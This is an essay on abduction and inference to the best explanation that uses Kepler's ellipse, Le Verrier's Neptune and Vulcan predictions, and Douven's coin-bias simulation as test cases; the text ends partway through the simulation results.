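| Peirce's schema | Kepler and Mars |
|---|---|
| "The surprising fact, C, is observed" | Mars is not where a circular orbit would put it. |
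| "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course" | If the orbit were a certain ellipse, Mars would appear just where Tycho saw it. |
| "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true" | Kepler has reason to suspect that the orbit is that ellipse. |

The schema supports only the very weak conclusion that there is "reason to suspect" that A is true, whereas the bean syllogism of 1878 concluded that the beans came from the bag. Peirce thought the inference was respectable because its conclusion was so weak. He distinguished an argument's validity from its strength, and held that outside deduction a valid argument can be weak. Such an argument is still logical if the person using it doesn't claim more strength for it than it has. The schema therefore justifies concluding that A is worth investigating, but not that A is true.

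Peirce applied this to Kepler in a 1902 manuscript, available on FromThePage. He wrote that Kepler at one stage found that the longitudes of Mars (its positions along the zodiac) fit an elliptical orbit. Kepler did not conclude that Mars really moved in an ellipse, but he was inclined to the idea strongly enough to test whether its predictions about other things, such as the latitudes, would come true. "This was an Abduction," Peirce added. On the modern account of inference to the best explanation, Kepler could have accepted the ellipse at this point if it explained the longitudes better than its rivals.

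A hypothesis must also be testable. In *Pragmatism*, a later part of the same lecture, Peirce said that the purpose of an explanatory hypothesis is to lead, through experiment, to expectations that will not be disappointed. Any hypothesis that experiments can verify may therefore be admissible, unless there are special reasons against it. Peirce even allowed "any flight of imagination" that eventually leads to a possible practical effect.

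### Proposing, predicting and testing

In Peirce's mature theory, abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction derives predictions from it, and induction tests them. Kepler went round this loop several times.

Kepler's first proposal was the circle with the equant. He deduced the distances between Mars and the Sun that it required, compared them with distances calculated from Tycho's observations, and found that they disagreed. He went back to abduction and proposed a circle with the area law. From this he deduced where Mars should be at each point of its year, but the predictions were wrong at the octants. The egg-shaped oval also failed there, with errors in the opposite direction. The ellipse passed, and he then deduced 28 positions of Mars and checked those.

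Each stage is prone to different errors. Kepler's deductions were long calculations by hand, and he made many arithmetical slips, so a hypothesis could seem to fail when he had only miscalculated. After the first oval failed, he spent several chapters checking whether his approximations had caused the failure. In the tests, a disagreement could also come from errors in Tycho's instruments or in the theory of the Earth's orbit. According to a modern recalculation that Tufts University cites, three of the four worst errors among the 28 positions came mainly from bad observations.

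Testing in this sense can show that a hypothesis is partly true. In *MS 841*, a 1908 manuscript hosted on FromThePage, Peirce described a "Gradual Induction" in which the inquirer re-estimates how much truth the hypothesis contains with each new instance. This fits Kepler's work well, because the circle was a good approximation and he could find the ellipse only by taking seriously how nearly right the circle was.

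Kepler's work was less orderly than the three stages suggest. The circle and the first ellipse failed by equal and opposite amounts, and the same calculations that refuted them also suggested the next hypothesis. According to Lugg, Whewell had already recognized that scientists learn from a failed hypothesis what is the case, as well as what isn't.

### Frankfurt's objections

Peirce said that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema does not introduce any, because the hypothesis A already appears in the second line, "if A were true, C would be a matter of course". Kepler could not have written that line about the ellipse until he had thought of the ellipse, so he cannot have got the idea by drawing the schema's conclusion.

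Peirce came close to saying this himself when he remarked, right after giving the schema, that nobody can conjecture A in this way until its "entire content" is present in the premise. He thought new ideas came from something closer to perception than to argument. In *The Three Cotary Propositions*, he said that abductive inference shades into perceptual judgment, with no sharp line between them. On this view, thinking of the ellipse would be like suddenly seeing a figure in a puzzle picture.

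As Mohammadian reports, Douglas Anderson defended the schema in the 1980s by arguing that A may occur to a person in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, so that it comes first in logic but not in time. This is possible, but it doesn't help much, because A might also have occurred to the person the day before. Michael Hoffmann put the objection more strongly in 1999, arguing that whatever the timing, the schema describes how A relates to the surprising fact but not how anyone comes up with A.

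A better reply is that the schema is for deciding which hypotheses to test, wherever they come from. Frankfurt himself found passages in which Peirce seems to mean that abduction *adopts* hypotheses for testing. This reading would explain why Peirce thought abduction belonged to logic, since people can select hypotheses deliberately and criticise one another for selecting them badly.

Frankfurt rejected this reading too, because the filter excludes too few hypotheses. Peirce knew that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact. He said that when a physicist meets a strange phenomenon in the laboratory, the cause might, for all anyone knows, be the conjunctions of the planets or some mystical word that the dowager empress of China pronounced a year ago. If the empress's word did have that power, the phenomenon would be a matter of course, so even this hypothesis would pass the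 filter.

Igor Douven answers this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Frankfurt assumes that a hypothesis makes a fact "a matter of course" whenever it accounts for the fact, and it may account for the fact just by entailing it. But hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that entailing a fact is enough to explain it. If making a fact "a matter of course" means explaining it satisfactorily, then perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do so, even if infinitely many entail the fact. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce meant this.

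Douven's answer rules out some bad hypotheses but not all of them. Mohammadian, drawing on earlier critics, gives the example of a scholar writing a paper. If someone had promised the scholar a million dollars for it, that would satisfactorily explain the writing. But nobody would bother to investigate this hypothesis, because it is improbable, and the schema doesn't take probability into account. So the schema can give a minimum condition for taking a hypothesis seriously, but an inquirer needs something else to choose among the hypotheses that meet it.

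Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), treated Kepler's discovery of the ellipse as abductive inference, which would give discovery a logic of its own. Tomis Kapitan, whose article The Commens Encyclopedia summarises, argues that thinking up a hypothesis is not an inference, and that choosing one to examine is practical reasoning, which is deductively valid when correct. Such reasoning might run: "I should test whichever hypothesis best serves my inquiry; this one does; so I should test it." On his account, neither step requires a third kind of inference besides deduction and induction.

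Mohammadian answers Kapitan's first point by arguing that even deduction has an uncontrolled part. Peirce divided inference into bringing the premises together, observing what follows from them, and judging that it does. You can decide to do the first and the last, but once the premises are in front of you, you can't help seeing what follows. An idea striking you could be the uncontrolled part of an abduction in the same way. The comparison is good up to a point, but everyone who sees the premises of a deduction clearly should see the same conclusion, and plenty of able astronomers had looked at Mars without seeing an ellipse.

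### An instinct for guessing right

If the schema admits so many hypotheses, it is odd that scientists ever find the true one. Peirce thought a physicist might imagine "trillions of trillions" of explanations for a phenomenon, yet gets close to the right one after a dozen guesses at most. Random guessing would have almost no chance of doing this. He inferred that people have an instinct for guessing, which he also called insight, that brings a few reasonable hypotheses to mind and keeps the wild ones away. He claimed only that this instinct was not overwhelmingly more often wrong than right.

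Peirce's explanation was evolutionary. The human mind developed in a world that obeys certain laws, so we should expect it to have some natural tendency to guess those laws. Mohammadian uses hunters as an example. If our ancestors had needed to test every possible idea about hunting, including the idea that they could kill mammoths with their bare hands, few would have survived, so those with a bias towards sensible ideas did better.

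Peirce also thought he had observed the instinct in practice. *Peirce's Vera Causa of Guessing* (Turrisi, 2005) discusses two cases from about 1907 in which he claimed that chance alone could not explain a correct guess. In Turrisi's reading, the guesser must trick himself to keep his ego from interfering.

The argument from numbers shows that scientists don't guess at random, but not that they guess by instinct. Kepler had studied astronomy for years. He took his circles, off-centre Suns and epicycles from other astronomers, and the mathematics of the ellipse from the ancient Greeks. Someone with this kind of training can dismiss the hypothesis about the empress of China without any special faculty. Peirce could answer that the training had to begin with people who had no earlier science to learn from. That is fair, but instinct then explains much less of what a modern physicist does.

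Counting successes can also mislead, because historians write about the physicist who found the right hypothesis in a dozen guesses and leave out those who died with the wrong one. Peirce's two striking guesses prove little unless we know how many failed guesses he forgot. His own third rule in 1878 was to record failures as honestly as successes.

Natural selection rewards good guesses about food, tools and other people, but not about the orbit of Mars. Peirce accepted that this limits how far the guessing instinct reaches. In 1898 he said that as we go further below the surface of nature, instinct stops giving definite answers, and that if it did give any we would have no reason to trust them. His favourite example of retroduction, Kepler's work on Mars, therefore comes from a field where, on his own theory, the instinct deserves little trust. The natural guess was a circular orbit, which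 misled astronomers for centuries, though in Peirce's defence the circle is wrong by less than half a per cent.

### Which hypothesis to test first

Even a dozen reasonable hypotheses may be too many to test. In "Hume on Miracles" (1901), part of which is online as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce observed that several able people may have to spend their whole working lives getting rid of a single hypothesis. His economy of research was meant to save money, time, thought and energy.

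Inquirers should weigh a hypothesis's breadth, or how much else it would explain, along with its plausibility and the resources needed to test it. Kepler's rule about speed and distance was worth testing on the Earth's orbit partly because it might apply to every planet if it held there.

Suppose your heating stops working. You think there is an 80 per cent chance that the pump has failed, which takes an hour to check, and a 10 per cent chance that a switch has tripped, which takes a minute to check. The remaining 10 per cent covers everything else. Assume that only one thing is wrong, that each check is conclusive, and that you stop when you find the fault.

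Checking the pump first takes 60 minutes, and in 20 per cent of cases you then spend one minute checking the switch. The average is 60 + 0.2 × 1 = 60.2 minutes. Checking the switch first takes one minute, and in 90 per cent of cases you then spend 60 minutes checking the pump. The average is 1 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 minutes. Starting with the switch is therefore faster on average, although the pump is eight times as likely to be the cause.

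The best hypothesis to test first is generally the one with the highest probability per minute of testing. With these numbers, the switch, which takes a minute to test, comes first as long as its probability is above about 1.3 per cent. The rule also deals with the hypotheses that worried Frankfurt. The empress's mystical word may pass the schema, but it is so improbable and so hard to test that it comes last, without anyone having to prove it false.

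The calculation leaves out what you learn from a test that fails. Peirce illustrated this in 1901 with the game of twenty questions, in which one side thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A beginner who asks whether it is Napoleon nearly always rules out only one possibility, whereas a good player tries to halve the possibilities each time, asking first whether it is a person and then whether the person is alive. Twenty such questions can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, which Peirce reckoned was more than the number of well-known things. He advised inquirers to break a hypothesis into its smallest parts and test only one at a time. Kepler did something like this when he separated the shape of the orbit from the planet's speed along it, two things that earlier astronomers had revised together.

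Peirce's criteria for choosing a hypothesis overlap a good deal with lists of explanatory virtues, and both include simplicity and breadth. An important difference is that Peirce treats these as reasons to start with a hypothesis, and how economical it is to test has no bearing on whether to believe it. Researchers have since used robots that test the functions of genes to measure how much choosing hypotheses this way can save.

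A practical weakness of the doctrine is that people must estimate how probable each hypothesis is, and what resources testing it will take, before they know the answer. Kepler could think of no physical cause for an elliptical orbit, so it seemed implausible to him, and he tried the more complicated egg-shaped orbit first. The ellipse would have been much easier to test because he was already using one in his calculations.

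## Neptune and Vulcan

Because the planets pull on one another, none of them follows Kepler's ellipse exactly. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation lets astronomers calculate how far these pulls shift each orbit. In the nineteenth century Uranus and Mercury both strayed from their calculated paths, and each time the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was responsible. Observers found Neptune, the planet he proposed for Uranus, in 1846, but Vulcan, the one he proposed for Mercury, does not exist.

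Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune and Vulcan, so the two cases make a good test of inference to the best explanation. Philosophers of science have argued over them since the early twentieth century, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014).

### The planet beyond Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers then realised that earlier observers had recorded it from 1690 onwards without knowing it was a planet. Nobody could reconcile the old records with the new observations. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845. He first recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, which reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. His calculations fill about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his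 own hand.

By June 1846 he was working through the possible causes. He rejected resistance from the ether (a substance that physicists then thought filled space), a large satellite of Uranus, and a comet. He would consider the possibility that Newton's law was not exact so far from the Sun only as a "last resort", because closer study had always ruled out such suggestions. That left a body pulling on Uranus slowly and continuously, which had to be a planet farther out. He first assumed that it was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, following Bode's law, a rule of thumb for the spacing of the planets.

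Le Verrier published an orbit on 31 August and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. He found a faint star that was missing from an excellent chart of that part of the sky, and the next night's observation confirmed that it was the planet. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude, as seen from the Sun, of 326°32′. The observed longitude was 327°24′, so he was off by 52 arcminutes, less than twice the width of the full Moon.

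John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England, and James Challis was searching for the planet from Cambridge. Challis recorded it on 12 August at a spot where he had seen nothing on 30 July, but he compared the two sets of observations only after hearing of Galle's discovery. Galle's chart had made the test very easy, and Peirce, in his economy of research, advised inquirers to look for such tests.

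Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction much more accurately than its orbit. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's and claimed that it could not be less than 35, but it is about 30. He also calculated that Neptune was more than twice as heavy as it is. In 1848 the physicist Jacques Babinet told the French Academy of Sciences that nobody still believed the calculated planet and the real one were the same. Le Verrier replied that his two errors had largely cancelled out, since a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as strongly as a lighter one nearby, though nothing could have made up for an error in direction.

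This was a good reply, but it means that more than one possible planet fitted the motion of Uranus. Part of what Le Verrier inferred was false, even in this success.

### The planet inside Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it is closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Ni (2005), in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, reproduces Le Verrier's figures for this motion. By his calculation the other planets should move the perihelion by 526.7 arcseconds a century, and Venus causes more than half of that. (An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.)

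In September 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion was moving 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newtonian theory predicted. His best evidence came from transits of Mercury across the face of the Sun, which observers can time precisely. He had records going back to 1697, and once he added the 38 arcseconds, his theory fitted every transit to within a second. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, with better data, raised the excess to about 43 arcseconds.

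Le Verrier again looked for causes. He could assume that Venus was a tenth heavier, but it would then change the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than astronomers observed. In a translation that PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes, he proposed "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" inside Mercury's orbit. He suggested a group because he found it odd that nobody had seen a single large planet cross the Sun.

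In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen an object cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier arrived unannounced at the doctor's home-made observatory on 31 December, questioned him closely, and reported the sighting to the Academy two days later. Le Verrier admitted that the object was too light to account for Mercury's motion, according to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), but he continued to believe in Vulcan.

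The transits he predicted did not happen. During the solar eclipse of July 1878, two experienced American astronomers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported unknown objects near the Sun, but the positions they gave did not agree, and a rival argued that they had seen ordinary stars. Astronomers kept searching during eclipses until 1908, when William Campbell and Charles Perrine of the Lick Observatory, having photographed three eclipses, declared the question closed.

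### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

By then astronomers had other explanations for Mercury's motion. In 1915 the German astronomer Erwin Freundlich reviewed four kinds, and Norton (2016) explains in *Inference to the Best Explanation* why Freundlich thought each one failed.

| Explanation | Objection |
|---|---|
| One or more unknown planets between the Sun and Venus | Astronomers would have seen a planet that heavy, and Newcomb could find no arrangement of smaller ones that worked. |
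| A flattened Sun | The Sun would have to be much flatter than it looks. |
| Gravity that weakens slightly faster with distance than Newton's law says | The same change would give the Moon the wrong motion. |
| The thin matter around the Sun that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky | There is too little of it. |

On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein gave a lecture on Mercury to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. He had just arrived at his general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. From it he derived an extra advance of the perihelion in each orbit:

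ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²))

Here ε is the advance in radians, a is half the long axis of the orbit, T is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, e is the eccentricity (how far the orbit departs from a circle), and c is the speed of light. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres, T is 88 days and e is 0.206. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. The advance left for Einstein to explain was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5.

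Einstein could not have adjusted his result for the advance of Mercury's perihelion, because his formula contains only quantities that people had already measured for other reasons. The American astronomer Asaph Hall, by contrast, had proposed raising the exponent in Newton's law slightly above 2, and the value 2.0000001574 was chosen to give the right advance. Norton finds that physicists at the time kept returning to the fact that Einstein's result could not be adjusted.

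But the excess in Mercury's motion had been public knowledge since 1859, and in 1878 Peirce had wanted people to state a hypothesis before making the observations that test it. Bayes' rule seems to go further, implying that an old fact can never support a new theory. If everyone already knows the evidence, P(E) is 1. If the theory entails the evidence, P(E | H) is also 1, and the posterior equals the prior. The usual solution is to ask how probable the evidence would have seemed to someone who did not yet know it. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) argues that Mercury's motion does confirm general relativity, because Einstein could derive it, as he told the mathematician David Hilbert, "without any guiding hypotheses".

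*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) shows that Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had tried to calculate Mercury's perihelion motion in 1913 with a draft of general relativity. They first got about 1,800 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The right answer for the draft was 18. Einstein kept quiet about this and carried on with the draft for two years, but he later listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving it up. So although he did not build the final theory to fit Mercury's motion, that motion was part of his reason for choosing it. The bending of starlight near the Sun, which British expeditions measured at an eclipse in 1919, was a test in Peirce's stricter sense.

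### Harman's rule and Lipton's virtues

In 1965 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman described the kind of reasoning that Le Verrier had used. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a person starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that it is true. Several hypotheses may explain the evidence, so first "one must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses". *Inferring and Explaining* quotes Harman's suggestion that a better hypothesis may be simpler or more plausible, explain more, or be less ad hoc, meaning less obviously made up to get round one awkward fact.

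Both of Le Verrier's planets could look ad hoc. According to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, the philosopher Karl Popper described Neptune as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from falsification. If so, the attempt was respectable, because Galle could use it to decide where to point his telescope. But Vulcan could be tested too, so testability does not distinguish the good inference to Neptune from the bad one to Vulcan.

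In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly right but explains hardly anything. Lipton argues that "best" must mean loveliest. Otherwise the rule would be to infer whatever seems most probable, which doesn't explain how scientists decide what is probable.

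Lipton's explanatory virtues are scope (covering more kinds of fact), precision (covering them more exactly), mechanism (describing how the cause works), unification (connecting things that seemed unrelated) and simplicity (making our overall picture of the world simpler). A lovely explanation has one or more of these, and often accounts for a contrast as well. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one maternity ward of his hospital caught childbed fever much more often than women in the other. Medical students who came straight from autopsies could explain the difference, because they examined women only in the ward with the higher rate. Overcrowding, bad food or something in the air of the district could not explain it if both wards had the same conditions.

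By these standards, Vulcan was a lovely explanation in 1859. It added one body, or a few, to a solar system that already contained many, and used a mechanism every astronomer understood. It explained why Mercury differed from the other planets, since a small body close to the Sun would disturb its nearest neighbour most. It also left Newton's law unchanged, which counted in its favour at the time.

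A lovelier explanation can be less probable. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks science need not aim at truth about unobservable things, objected that a better explanation has to say more, and a hypothesis that says more has more ways of being false. This is certainly true when one hypothesis merely adds detail to another. "There is a planet beyond Uranus" had to be at least as probable as Le Verrier's full description of its orbit, which turned out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the point is not at all obvious for hypotheses that contradict each other, and most scientific choices are between such rivals.

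Norton thinks philosophers overrate loveliness. If astronomers had found Vulcan where Le Verrier expected it, he argues, Newton's theory would have accounted for all of Mercury's motion. General relativity would still have added its 43 arcseconds, so it would have been in serious trouble, however beautiful it was. In his view, Einstein's success depended almost entirely on the failure of the rival explanations. Einstein himself claimed only that the result was "an important confirmation" of his theory.

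Norton is right that loveliness can't save a theory that observations contradict. But Lipton offers loveliness as a guide to which hypothesis is probably true on the evidence so far, and a guide can be useful even if later evidence overrules it. Vulcan is more of a problem for Lipton, because in that case loveliness favored a false hypothesis.

### Where the modern rule departs from Peirce

Under Peirce's 1903 schema, we conclude only that there is reason to suspect a hypothesis is true and rely on later tests to determine whether it is, whereas Harman's rule lets us infer that the hypothesis is true.

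McAuliffe looked for the origin of the confusion between abduction and inference to the best explanation in influential discussions by Harman, van Fraassen, Paul Thagard and Lipton. Lipton, for example, wrote in a 2000 article that Peirce developed a version of inference to the best explanation under the name of abduction. In addition to his logical objection, Campos argues that equating the two obscures how much of scientific reasoning inference to the best explanation is supposed to cover.

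Le Verrier's announcement of 31 August 1846 gives some reason to treat abduction and inference to the best explanation as one kind of reasoning, which people can use with more or less confidence. He urged observers to look for the planet while it was well placed in the sky, and he also wrote that his theory was "the expression of the truth", more than three weeks before Galle identified the planet. He used the same list of rival explanations, and the same reasons for rejecting them, to show both that the planet was worth looking for and that it was there.

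*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter published in 2025, also rejects using "abduction" only for generating hypotheses and "inference to the best explanation" only for confirming them. It argues that philosophers should start from what scientists do, and that scientists sometimes use abduction for confirmation. Mohammadian takes a middle position in *Abduction – the Context of Discovery + Underdetermination = Inference to the Best Explanation*. The context of discovery is the stage at which people think up hypotheses, and underdetermination is the problem that several hypotheses may fit the same evidence. Mohammadian argues that abduction and inference to the best explanation share a common core and differ for historical reasons.

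Abduction and inference to the best explanation have a common core, but Vulcan is a good reason to keep two names. In 1859 Vulcan was an excellent hypothesis to test because it was plausible, anyone with a small telescope could help look for the planet, and a failure would teach astronomers something. When the hypothesis failed, nothing had gone wrong with the abduction by Peirce's standards, whereas anyone who followed Harman's rule would have believed in a planet that did not exist.

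### The best of a bad lot

Le Verrier's inference about Mercury could have failed in several ways. The 38 arcseconds might have been an observational error, as Lescarbault's planet was. Several hypotheses might have fitted the number equally well, as they did for Neptune. The true explanation might not have been on his list. The background theory might also have been false, and it was, because the figure of 526.7 arcseconds assumed that Newton's law was exact when it is only approximately true.

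Van Fraassen made this last possibility into a general objection in 1989. (He also argued that anyone who gives extra probability to good explanations can be led into bets that are sure to lose.) Harman's rule compares the hypotheses people have thought of, so it leads to the truth only if the true one is usually among them. Otherwise it picks "the best of a bad lot". People hardly ever consider every possible explanation. To trust the rule, van Fraassen argued, they would have to assume they have a special tendency to hit on the right one, and he saw no reason to believe that. Peirce did believe in such a tendency, but he trusted it less the further a subject lay from everyday life.

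Nobody had general relativity in 1859, so Le Verrier could have ranked his candidate explanations perfectly and still have been wrong. He did know of the idea that Newton's law might not be exact. This turned out to be true, but it was too vague for anyone to prefer because it predicted nothing about Mercury. When Hall gave the idea a definite form in 1894, that form was false.

J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays is a less obvious case. In 1897 he concluded that the rays were charged particles, partly because he could not see how a uniform magnetic field would bend a wave. Waves bend when they travel faster in one place than in another, and a uniform field is the same everywhere. As Norton points out, quantum theory later described another way for magnetic fields to act on waves, and experiments in 1927 showed that electrons also behave like waves. Thomson had discovered the electron, but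 his argument against waves worked only because he had not considered waves of this kind.

### Testing the repairs on Vulcan

Philosophers have proposed several ways to fix the rule. Alan Musgrave would accept the best explanation only if it is satisfactory, and Lipton only if it is "sufficiently good". This lets scientists decline to choose when all the candidates are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has given a criterion for "good enough".

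Vulcan shows how hard it would be to set a standard for accepting a hypothesis. A standard that accepted Neptune on 31 August 1846, before Galle had looked, would probably have accepted Vulcan too, since the two hypotheses had nearly the same virtues. The one clear difference was that people had long watched the Sun and should have seen a large planet crossing it. Le Verrier noticed this, and a strict reader in 1859 might have rejected Vulcan for that reason. But that rejection would have rested on a missing observation, which Lescarbault seemed to supply within months. Requiring such an observation is sensible, but it would only have delayed the mistake.

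Theo Kuipers would weaken the conclusion instead. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. According to the encyclopedia, the bad-lot argument fails against this version, since the best of a bad lot may well be closer to the truth than the rest.

Vulcan is a harder case for Kuipers than that suggests. His rule doesn't need the truth to be among the hypotheses considered, but it does need better explanations to be closer to the truth. In 1859 Vulcan was a much better explanation than the vague idea that Newton's law fails near the Sun, yet the vague idea was closer to the truth, at least about why Mercury moves as it does. Kuipers's rule would have ranked them the wrong way round. He could answer that a bare suspicion about gravity explains nothing and so was never a proper rival. The remaining rival would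 then be a heavier Venus, and it is not clear that positing a nonexistent planet is closer to the truth than giving a real planet the wrong mass.

The third repair is to add "none of these" to the list, so that one item must be true. Lipton suggested something like this in 1993. If the list of 1859 consisted of a planet, a group of small planets and a heavier Venus, then "none of these" was the right answer. But it would have ranked last as an explanation, because it predicted no figure to compare with the 38 arcseconds and gave no reason why Mercury should be the planet affected.

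Assigning probabilities does not make it easier to allow for explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose that in 1859 you gave the listed explanations a combined prior of 0.9 and "none of these" a prior of 0.1, and that the evidence had a likelihood of 0.2 if one of the listed explanations was true. To apply Bayes' rule, you also need the likelihood of the evidence if none of them was true. If you choose 0.02, the posterior for "none of these" is about 1 per cent. If you choose 1, it is about 36 per cent. Nobody could have said which likelihood was right, because it depends on theories that nobody had thought of. Still, an astronomer who gave "none of these" some probability would have been less surprised by Einstein's explanation than one who gave it none.

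### The record

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), used historical cases to argue that scientists do overlook good theories, as van Fraassen had said they could. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had while failing to think of another that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Stanford drew most of his examples from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concluded that today's scientists are probably overlooking such alternatives too, at least in their most fundamental theories.

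Mercury fits this pattern well, since the excess precession that Le Verrier reported in 1859 would have supported general relativity if anyone had known of the theory. Neptune doesn't fit, since Le Verrier's list of explanations for Uranus's motion included the correct one, perhaps because he was choosing among familiar kinds of object rather than theories of gravity. But Mercury looked like the same kind of problem, and only the failure to find Vulcan showed that it wasn't.

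Defenders of the rule also appeal to history. In the 1980s Richard Boyd pointed out that scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments and judge data, and that these methods work remarkably well. He argued that the best explanation of this success is that the theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation, he concluded that this kind of inference must be reliable.

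Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that Boyd used an inference to the best explanation to show that such inferences can be trusted. Stathis Psillos replied in 1999 that there are two kinds of circular argument. The first kind has its own conclusion among its premises and is always worthless. The second kind, which includes Boyd's argument, only uses the rule that it defends, and Psillos held that this is acceptable if using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable result.

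The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a parody in which scientists always infer the *worst* explanation. Their theories fail all the time. The worst explanation of these failures is that their rule is reliable, so they use the rule to conclude that it is. Psillos can exclude these scientists because he also requires that people have no reason to doubt the rule, and they have plenty. But inference to the best explanation has also led people to false conclusions, and nobody has said how many should make them begin to doubt it.

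Psillos accepts that Boyd's argument may not persuade anyone who distrusts inference to the best explanation, but he thinks the argument can still reassure people who already trust the rule. It probably achieves that modest aim, but van Fraassen was asking for something else.

A simpler defence avoids the circle by counting cases. Each time an inference to the best explanation turns out to be correct, that is some evidence that such inferences are reliable, just as each black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. The encyclopedia's example of a success is Neptune. The count must also include failures such as Vulcan, which are easy to leave out because textbooks give them less space. It also depends on which inferences people treat as similar. In 1859 Le Verrier had correctly predicted one unseen planet, Neptune, and had no failures of that kind. That success was a good part of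 why other astronomers took Vulcan seriously.

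## A coin of unknown bias

The philosopher Igor Douven used a computer simulation to test how often reasoning like Le Verrier's succeeds on a much simpler problem. A coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is unknown, and the eleven hypotheses are that it is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Two simulated reasoners see the same tosses. One follows Bayes' rule, and the other also gives extra probability to whichever hypothesis best explains the tosses so far.

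### The bonus

Douven published his rule in 2013. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

P_new(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + f(Hᵢ, E)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + f(Hⱼ, E)]

P is the probability before the evidence E, P_new is the probability after it, and Σⱼ means "add up over all the hypotheses". In the coin simulations, the best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the tosses so far most probable. The bonus f is a fixed number c for the best explanation and 0 for the others. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If c is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule.

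Suppose every hypothesis has a prior of 1/11 and the first toss is heads. The total probability of heads is 0.5, because the eleven biases average a half. Bayes' rule gives "always heads" a posterior of

(1/11 × 1) / 0.5 ≈ 0.18

and a bonus of 0.1 raises this to

(1/11 × 1 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.32

If the next toss is tails, "always heads" is false, and the bonus goes to the fair coin.

| Bias | Heads: Bayes' rule | Heads: with bonus | Heads, then tails: Bayes' rule | Heads, then tails: with bonus |
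|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

After two tosses, Bayes' rule gives biases of 0.5 and 0.6 nearly equal probabilities, which seems right on so little evidence. The reasoner with the bonus considers a bias of 0.5 nearly four times as probable as 0.6. This reasoner's result also depends on how often they update. Their probability that the coin is fair is 0.39 if they update after each toss and 0.49 if they update once after both. Bayes' rule gives 0.15 either way.

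### Faster, but less accurate on average

For each bias, Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded the toss at which each reasoner first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9. The most common such toss was earlier with the bonus for every bias.

Suppose a toss has a probability of about 0.5 on every hypothesis still being considered. Bayes' rule then leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses almost unchanged. A bonus of 0.1 for the leading hypothesis multiplies the probability of every other hypothesis by 0.5/0.6, which reduces it by a sixth. After a dozen such tosses with the same leader, its rivals keep only about 11 per cent of the probability they had. The reasoner therefore settles on a true hypothesis sooner, but also becomes overconfident if the leader is false.

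Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between each hypothesis's probability and its truth value (1 if it is true, 0 if it is false). A lower score is better. After one head, the bonus improves the score from 0.76 to 0.53 if the coin always lands heads, but worsens it from 0.95 to 1.02 if the coin is fair.

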